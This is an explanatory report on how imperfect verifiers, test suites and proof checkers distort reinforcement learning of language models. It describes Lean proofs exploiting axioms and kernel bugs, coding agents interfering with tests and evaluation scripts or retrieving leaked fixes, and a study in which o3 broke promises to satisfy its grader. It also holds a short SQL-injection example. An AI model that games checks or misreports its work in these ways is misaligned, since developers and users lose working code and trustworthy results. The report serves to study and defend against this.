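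The demonstrated faults understate the problem, because these programs cannot detect when a true, consistent statement expresses a different problem from the one intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could detect these mismatches, using 92 problems with known errors or corrections. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its objections were right, so a person would have to read about four objections for each real mismatch. The model did worst at identifying errors in the original problems, and only slightly better with mistranslated goals and premises.

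Few published studies measure how often automatic translation preserves meaning. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers this system accepted, 84.5% were right. Mistranslation presumably caused most of the errors, since proof checkers so rarely err. Rule-based answer checkers have a precision of at least 99% on mathematics with short answers. The two figures come from different problems, but a developer has little reason to translate every answer where a plain comparison works. Translating each problem once, before training, at least lets a person review the formal statement.

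Faulty statements can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with demonstrated faults, none of which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B or Kimina-Prover-8B had solved. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover solved three of the problems and Kimina-Prover solved two. In ProofNet, many faulty statements were too weak, and the provers scored lower on the corrected version.

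Some statements are hard even for an expert to check. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries lack much of what modern research needs. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, doesn't define some of the objects in the Hodge conjecture, so a recent attempt just to state the conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines. Readers can also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. The Xena post looked at 290 theorems from OpenAI that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

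### Ways around the kernel

A policy can also earn the reward without proving anything if the surrounding setup is careless. The simplest way is to use an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Benchmark files often create one by accident, because Lean lets later theorems rely on a theorem whose proof is `sorry`:

```lean
theorem goal : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem answer : 2 + 2 = 5 := goal
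```

If the first line is in the problem file and the policy writes the second, searching the policy's text for `sorry` finds nothing. Running `#print axioms answer` detects the use of `sorry` because it lists `sorryAx`, the axiom behind it.

Bugs outside the kernel have also let bad proofs through. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the search tactic `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. They show that a prover can stumble on a loophole that its developers missed, but they are too few to support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that trained provers will exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

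The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by running compiled code, so its result is only as reliable as the compiler. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. A function for cutting up strings returned an empty string according to its logical definition, but the whole original string when compiled. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction anything can be proved in Lean. Checking the axiom list also exposes this proof as invalid, because `native_decide` adds a fourth axiom to the list.

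Listing the axioms a proof uses does not reveal a bug in the kernel itself. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of one such bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report.

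A second kernel makes such attacks harder but not impossible. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* reports that nanoda, the kernel written in Rust, did not have the bug, but that Kumar built a proof that exploited both it and a separate bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists fixes for three kernel bugs found through adversarial testing with AI.

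### Standard safeguards

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for a proof that may be designed to mislead than for an honest attempt. A developer should use the stricter checks on proofs from a policy in training, because training reinforces any trick that gets a proof accepted.

The usual tool for this is Lean's comparator. The developer supplies one file with the trusted statement and another with the policy's proof. Comparator checks that the policy proved exactly the trusted statement and used only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones, then runs the proof through the kernel again. It can also run nanoda, though this is off in the sample configuration. Only accepted proofs need this second check, since a rejected proof cannot be a false positive.

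Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend several further precautions:

- Declare unsolved problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Lean then checks that the statement makes sense but does not let anyone cite it.
- Switch off `autoImplicit`, a setting that turns a mistyped name into a new variable without an error message.
- Forbid `native_decide` and new axioms.
- Use a Lean version with the known bugs fixed, and record which versions of Lean and Mathlib the statements belong to, because definitions change.

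A developer can check the formal statements by having a prover try to prove the negation of each one and, separately, try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses alone. If either attempt succeeds, the statement needs repair. A person should also compare a sample of the statements with the original problems, starting with those for which the policy found a surprisingly short proof.

### Credit for a nearly complete proof

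None of these safeguards helps a policy that almost succeeds, because a proof that fails only at the last step still gets no reward. Ulusan and colleagues propose using learned judges to give partial credit, but those judges were unreliable in the tests described earlier.

Splitting the theorem into lemmas gives partial credit without a learned judge. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and the policy proves each of them in half of its attempts, independently. An attempt at the whole theorem succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so a group of 32 attempts contains a success only 3% of the time. If the developer poses each lemma as its own problem, almost every group contains both successes and failures, and Lean still checks every proof.

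Someone has to choose the lemmas, though, and they may be false or useless. If the policy chooses its own lemmas, it could earn rewards by proving trivial ones. The developer should choose the lemmas before the policy starts, or reward only those used in a finished proof of the main theorem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest formal proofs of 2026 show how much can be proved by dividing a theorem into lemmas. These projects used Lean to select which proofs to keep rather than to train a model, but a training run would use the same check as its reward.

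Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. People occasionally set priorities and wrote the one-line statement of the goal. The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements. An agent could prove a theorem by assuming the statements below it in the graph, while other agents worked on those. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

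This arrangement depends on the intermediate statements being true, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early. One false lemma passed a review on the last day, but a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

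The platform had checked each theorem separately, but not whether they fitted together. The team therefore recompiled everything from source as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had needed any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator confirmed the statement and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel, and nanoda also accepted the proof. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, so this check would be too slow to use as the reward for each attempt.

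A mistake in one of the agents' many intermediate definitions could not have weakened the result. The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and the build also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from it. Many of the intermediate theorems, however, are restricted versions of famous results, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

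### The finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, counts 2.05 million declarations and 715 papers and books.

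This statement is much harder to check than Fermat's. It has to define every group on the list, including the 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, and Mathlib lacks most of those. The relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing, because a statement that omitted one would be false and should have no proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition that admits too much, since a longer list makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it.

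The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations that its team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton and colleagues avoided the faulty argument by taking a different route.

Most of the other errors were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses. Developers who turn published theorems into training problems will run into the same kinds of error. A theorem missing a hypothesis may be false, in which case even a perfect translation gives the policy a statement that has no proof.

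## Predicting and detecting how checker errors distort training

Answer checkers reject some correct answers, and test suites accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi concluded from a survey of 58 studies that how much these errors distort training depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to produce them. Random errors mostly slow training down. An error that the policy can trigger at will may ruin training, even if the checker rarely errs at the start.

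### Random errors

Let *a* be the checker's false-positive rate and *b* its false-negative rate. Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of one depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A correct attempt then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often.

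GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share *c* of the attempts is correct, the mean is *a* + *Jc*, and on average the subtraction leaves

$$\text{correct attempt: } J(1-c), \qquad \text{wrong attempt: } -Jc$$

With a perfect checker, the two values are 1 − *c* and −*c*. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by *J*. For *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, correct attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. *J* is then 0.7, so the signal is 30% weaker but keeps the correct direction.

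GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + Jc$$

where *q* is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. If half the attempts are correct, the gap is 1.41 instead of 2, again a loss of about 30%. If only a tenth are correct, it is 1.58 instead of 3.33, a loss of more than half. In that case two thirds of the accepted attempts are wrong (0.18 out of 0.27), and yet the average update still favours the correct ones. These figures assume large groups.

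The theory predicts that a policy improves when *J* is positive, stays the same when *J* is zero and gets worse when *J* is negative. As long as *J* is positive, random errors should affect only how fast the policy improves, and halving *J* should roughly double the number of steps needed. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. The table gives the percentage of validation problems solved after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

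| False-positive rate *a* | False-negative rate *b* | *J* | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Training with the checker from the worked example gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with a perfect checker. The runs were too short to show whether longer training would close the gap. They also left out the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With that penalty, the theory predicts that accuracy settles at a level that depends on *J*, so the gap would remain.

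At the same *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for a difference in this direction. For a policy that solves 13% of its problems and is trained with groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and inverted all the test results in a GRPO group with a fixed probability. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. At a probability of 15%, the average advantage is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 of its normal size, the same *J* as in the worked example.

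Later papers cite this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise, but the revised version no longer gives a threshold. Averaged over two late evaluations, the policy's score at every tested noise rate up to 20% was within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without noise, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

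Errors that affect single attempts lower scores more than errors that affect a whole group. At an error rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0 to 89.1, inverting separate attempts lowered it to 86.4, and flipping separate test results lowered it to 85.4. *J* is 0.8 in all three cases, so it does not fully determine the outcome even for random errors. The 86.4 and 85.4 figures come from two runs each.

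Tolerance for reward errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate (*J* = 0.4).

### Errors the policy can trigger

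Real checkers rarely err at random. A checker with too wide a tolerance accepts the same near miss every time, and a policy can learn to exploit that. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write. They built one kind of error at a time into the checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model then got right in a single attempt.

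| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
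| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. The policy learned some arithmetic at first, but once nearly every response contained the word, every response earned the reward and there was nothing left to learn from. When the word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, since nothing ran the code. This replaced the step-by-step arithmetic, and accuracy fell far below its level before training.

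*J* does not predict this. The keyword checkers never reject a correct answer, so *b* is 0, *J* = 1 − *a* cannot be negative, and the formula predicts slow learning at worst. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that all wrong attempts are alike and that *a* is fixed. A wrong response with the keyword earns as much reward as a correct response and is much easier to write, so the policy writes more such responses and *a* rises towards 1.

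To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t* as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage each attempt would get from a perfect checker. A negative value means that attempts with the trigger are usually worse than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

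| Rewarded phrase | Attempts containing it before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |

The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over. The phrase "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign, but the policy wrote it less often and stopped using it as its arithmetic improved.

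A trigger has to be reachable because training reinforces only what the policy writes. Each of these runs sampled 256 attempts per step, or 128,000 in 500 steps. At its original frequency, a phrase that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 13 times, so training could reinforce it, while a phrase written once in ten million attempts would almost certainly never appear. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded "python" in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and trained normally.

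Whether training reaches a checker error can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics problems with the same model judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. One healthy run therefore does not rule out a collapse in the next.

False negatives are less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then learned arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo kept using English but repeated words until the language detector misclassified the text.

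A checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much it will harm training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But the policy trained with the one-sided checker ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed all its answers in one direction.

Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

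Plesner and colleagues saw what may be the same process with a real judge. They had a language model predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. They made only one run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

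### A preregistered experiment with leaky tests

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors. In July 2026, Zhang studied how the natural gaps in a widely used test suite affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them and the criteria for judging them before seeing the data.

The experiment compares two sets of training runs that differ only in the tests used for the reward. Each set has five runs with different random seeds, and every run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. A program earned the reward in the leaky runs by passing MBPP's few original tests, while in the strict runs it had to pass the many more extra tests from EvalPlus. The extra tests were also used to score both sets of policies on 292 held-out problems.

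The leaky runs earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the held-out problems, the policies from the strict runs scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as tolerable. Both sets of policies had improved by 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP problems, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

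About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky runs failed the extra tests, but Zhang could confirm only about half of these as wrong. The confirmed share fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing programs that failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. The 95% interval for the final share runs from 36 to 61% because the cases cluster in a few problems.

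Even so, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantages went to incorrect programs.

The policy apparently did not learn to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, and on the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. This is probably because each gap in the tests is specific to one problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task gets no reward on the next, whereas the word "python" was rewarded on every sum.

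A small audit before training predicted which problems would produce the most false rewards. Zhang had the model write 16 programs per problem and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the problems' false rewards during training. On the 77 problems that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

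However, sixteen samples are too few to rule out gaps in a problem's tests. Programs written during training exposed gaps in 74 problems that had passed the audit. The audit also needs a stricter test suite for comparison, and a developer may have to build one for at least a sample of problems. Fixing the worst suites first is efficient, because 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of the false rewards.

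Training on leaky tests may have done some local damage. On the 47 held-out problems whose original tests were leaky, the policies from the leaky runs scored 1.60 points lower than those from the strict runs. Five problems accounted for most of this gap, and the gap reversed when Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model. The main results held in that model and in a Llama model. The audit again predicted the false rewards in both, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Six further leaky runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in the share of false rewards, though the Llama runs could have missed a moderate rise.

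All these models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and write short functions. There are many more ways to pass without solving the problem with a larger policy, a longer run or a task that gives access to files. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary gaps in tests can be harmless on a small scale, but it provides little evidence about agents that work on whole repositories.

### Learning only from rejected attempts

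When tests let wrong solutions pass, another response is to trust only the failures. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write programs for three collections of coding problems. Between 21 and 65% of the programs that passed the public example tests were wrong. On logic puzzles, 73% of the solutions accepted by a checker that tested only the format and the permitted values were wrong.

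Their method, NOPO, makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. For a group of *G* attempts of which the checker accepts *k*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where π is the probability of the attempt under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the frozen reference copy and β is a positive constant. The push against a rejected attempt weakens once the attempt has become much less likely than it was under the reference copy. The factor *k*/*G* reduces the update when few attempts pass and removes it when none do, because lowering the probability of eight failures gives no indication of what the policy should write instead.

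On average across five benchmarks, NOPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. For Qwen3-8B, NOPO reached 52.1% and GRPO reached 48.3%. This measure favours policies that keep trying different approaches. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that GRPO concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, so NOPO's lead may be smaller when only one attempt counts.

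NOPO also depends on the checker rejecting only wrong answers. Sound example tests in programming contests meet this condition, but the hidden tests for many repository tasks reject correct fixes, and some answer checkers reject correct answers because of their form.

### Gaming by coding agents

A coding agent may pass a test suite by finding a leaked solution or interfering with the tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* classifies such behaviour in attempts by one of the team's models during training. The team had already taken the precautions against leaks described earlier, such as removing later commits. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of attempts.

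| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Attempts with it that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Adapting the patch to the evaluation | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Interfering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Interfering with the tests | 3.69 | 47.29 |
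| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32 | 72.34 |

Most of these behaviours went with a below-average pass rate, which suggests that the precautions had removed much of their benefit. But these figures are correlations, and an agent may resort to tricks mainly on tasks it cannot solve, in which case the tricks could still be raising its pass rate. Retrieving the solution was rare but clearly effective, so training would tend to reinforce it.

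The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network requests and edits for suspicious patterns and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, a model reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

A solution counted as "hacked" if it passed the tests but set off the monitor. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks with a hacked solution was 28.57% without monitoring during training and 0.56% with it. The share with a clean solution rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, was 68.8% without monitoring and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the policy that produced fewer clean solutions.

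The paper uses the monitor itself to measure hacking, so part of the drop could come from tricks the monitor misses. Training against a monitor rewards such tricks, and the paper gives no independent count of them.

Whether a policy discovers cheating depends on the model and what it has learned before. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its own tests. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. A second group of six models first imitated solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. A developer who trains on another model's solutions should therefore remove any that contain cheating, even if they are very rare.

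### Learning to please the grader

Training on many imperfect checkers may also teach a model a general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader is right, a model that aims to satisfy it behaves exactly like one that aims to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

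The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores what the grader rewards, the documents about the grader should not make it more likely to break the promise.

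| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A milder version of the test used harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the preference for the grader's side over the users' or developers' side again grew during training. When the documents put two parties in conflict and neither was the grader, the preference between them changed little.

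Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 points after such training.

The trend differed between evaluations, and the o3 versions are not the released model. The results still matter for anyone building a checker, because a policy that reasons about its grader may be able to guess where the checker is weak instead of finding a loophole by chance. Rare triggers would then be easier to reach than expected from their frequencies in the arithmetic experiments.

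### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often, so *J* is 0 and the theory predicts no gain.

The effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

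- The limit that GRPO puts on each update is not neutral. With random rewards it can favour whatever the model already tends to write, and this model tends to reason in a code-like style that suits these problems.
- The model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
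- The decisive factor is the strength of the model. Supporters of this view calculate that the bias from the update limit is too small to matter, and they found gains in some models from other families.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Memorised problems are the best-supported reason to distrust the headline figure, since the gain is much smaller on newer problems, but memorisation doesn't explain how a random reward would bring the memories out. Rad and colleagues trained a general Qwen model on programming problems using a checker with *J* = 0, and it gained just 0.6 points, much as the theory predicts.

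A higher score on an old benchmark does not prove that a checker works. Developers can find out how much of the gain would have happened anyway by doing a short control run with random rewards.

### What to log during training

The most useful thing to record alongside the reward is an independent score. The regular check on held-out problems recommended earlier for learned rewards can provide this score for checkers too, if the held-out problems have stricter tests or carefully checked answers. Changes in the gap between the reward and this score matter more than its size. In Zhang's leaky runs, the reward was too high by a roughly constant amount, which did little harm, whereas a growing gap suggests that the policy has found something to exploit.

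A model judge may be a weak source for the independent score if the policy is strong. Zhang tested whether two large models could tell falsely accepted programs from correct ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct program higher in 89% of comparisons when the small policy had written the programs, but in only 62% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written them. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 79% and 64%. The models did no better when judging each other's programs, which suggests that strong models' errors are hard for any judge to detect.

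The second thing to log is the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start of training and again later, because both rates can change as the policy does. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 attempts. A person examines 100 of the accepted attempts and finds 10 wrong, then examines 100 of the rejected ones and finds 5 correct. Scaled up, the checker accepted 60 wrong attempts and rejected 20 correct ones. There are then 560 correct attempts and 440 wrong ones in all, which gives

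$$a = \frac{60}{440} \approx 0.14, \qquad b = \frac{20}{560} \approx 0.04, \qquad J \approx 0.83$$

The person should also note what the false positives have in common. Ten responses that share an opening phrase or an odd format are much more worrying than ten unrelated mistakes, because the policy can learn to repeat a shared feature. For agents, the log should include the commands and network requests behind each accepted patch.

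Finally, a developer who wants to draw general conclusions about a checker should train models from more than one family, several times each. A checker that seems harmless with one model may have an error that only another model can trigger. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, in which random rewards have produced the most striking gains.

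## Measuring code quality that passing tests does not show

Even a test suite without errors only compares a program's outputs with the expected ones. Two programs can return the same outputs and still differ in how fast they run, how easily a programmer can change them and whether an attacker can misuse them. Suppose the task is to list the different pages that one customer of a website has visited, in alphabetical order:

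```python
def pages_1(db, customer):
    """Return the distinct pages a customer visited, in order."""
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT DISTINCT page FROM visits WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY page",
        (customer,))
    return [page for (page,) in rows]

def pages_2(db, customer):
    q = "SELECT page FROM visits WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"
    x = []
    for r in db.execute(q):
        if r[0] not in x:
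            x.append(r[0])
    for i in range(len(x)):
        for j in range(len(x) - 1):
            if x[j] > x[j + 1]:
                x[j], x[j + 1] = x[j + 1], x[j]
    return x
```

The test database holds four visits: Ann viewed "news", "home" and "news" again, and Bob viewed "shop".

```python
for pages in (pages_1, pages_2):
    assert pages(db, "ann") == ["home", "news"]
    assert pages(db, "bob") == ["shop"]
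```

Both functions pass, so both would earn the full reward. But `pages_2` sorts by repeatedly comparing neighbours, which takes about 100 million comparisons for a customer with 10,000 different pages. A programmer who wants to change the order must first recognise that the nested loops are a sort. The function also pastes the customer's name into the database query. Someone who enters the name `x' OR '1'='1` gets every customer's pages, because the part after `OR` is always true. This attack, called SQL injection, fails against `pages_1`, which sends the name separately from the query.

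Two more tests would expose most of this. One would run the function on 10,000 pages with a time limit, and the other would check that the malicious name returns an empty list. But no check on the outputs can show that `x` and `q` are unhelpful names.

### Speed and security

Kadam's October 2026 review of 628 studies on improving model-written code takes three qualities from an international software standard. Efficiency is a program's running time and memory use relative to a reference solution. Security is freedom from known kinds of weakness, such as injection. Maintainability is how easily a programmer can understand and modify the code, which depends on its naming, structure, complexity and documentation. Tests can check efficiency and security, but ordinary test suites rarely do.

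Running time is an unreliable measure of a program's efficiency. In one experiment that Kadam cites, running times varied by 12% from run to run, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. If a GRPO group consisted of eight equally fast programs, dividing by the standard deviation would turn this timing noise into full-sized advantages. Counting instructions avoids most of the noise but misses time spent waiting for a disk or a network.

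Test inputs also have to be large enough to reveal differences in speed. On four rows of data, `pages_2` would look fast too. When researchers reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times each with the supplied tests, only 6.11% of the solutions that the benchmarks presented as fast were significantly faster than the standard ones.

A scanner checks security with little effort by searching the code for dangerous patterns without running it. Scanners disagree widely. On the same generated programs, Bandit flagged 28 to 46% and CodeQL 9 to 17%. CodeQL also found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed in Java code. An exploit test attacks the running program. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Both methods need to be combined with functional tests, because a program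 that does nothing would pass either one.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) applies such tests to coding agents. Its benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 feature requests for large GitHub projects, built from real security incidents that developers later fixed. The requests cover 79 categories of weakness, and the agent has to infer the security requirements. In the original study, 57% of one agent's solutions worked, but only 11.8% were secure.

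The leading models of October 2026 still have this problem. In Kadam's tests, each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, so each wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. The rate for ordinary requests is probably lower, since SusVibes concentrates on places where human developers had made mistakes. A reward based only on functional tests would still reinforce all of those insecure solutions.

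### Code that is hard to change

The oldest measures of maintainability count branches. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, so `pages_2`, with three loops and two conditions, scores 6. Cognitive complexity also adds a point for each level of nesting, so `pages_2` scores 9 and `pages_1` at most 1. These scores differ between the two functions, but they may mostly reflect length. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, the measures provided little information once the researchers controlled for size. Another common measure, the Maintainability Index, gave its maximum score of 100% to output that was effectively empty.

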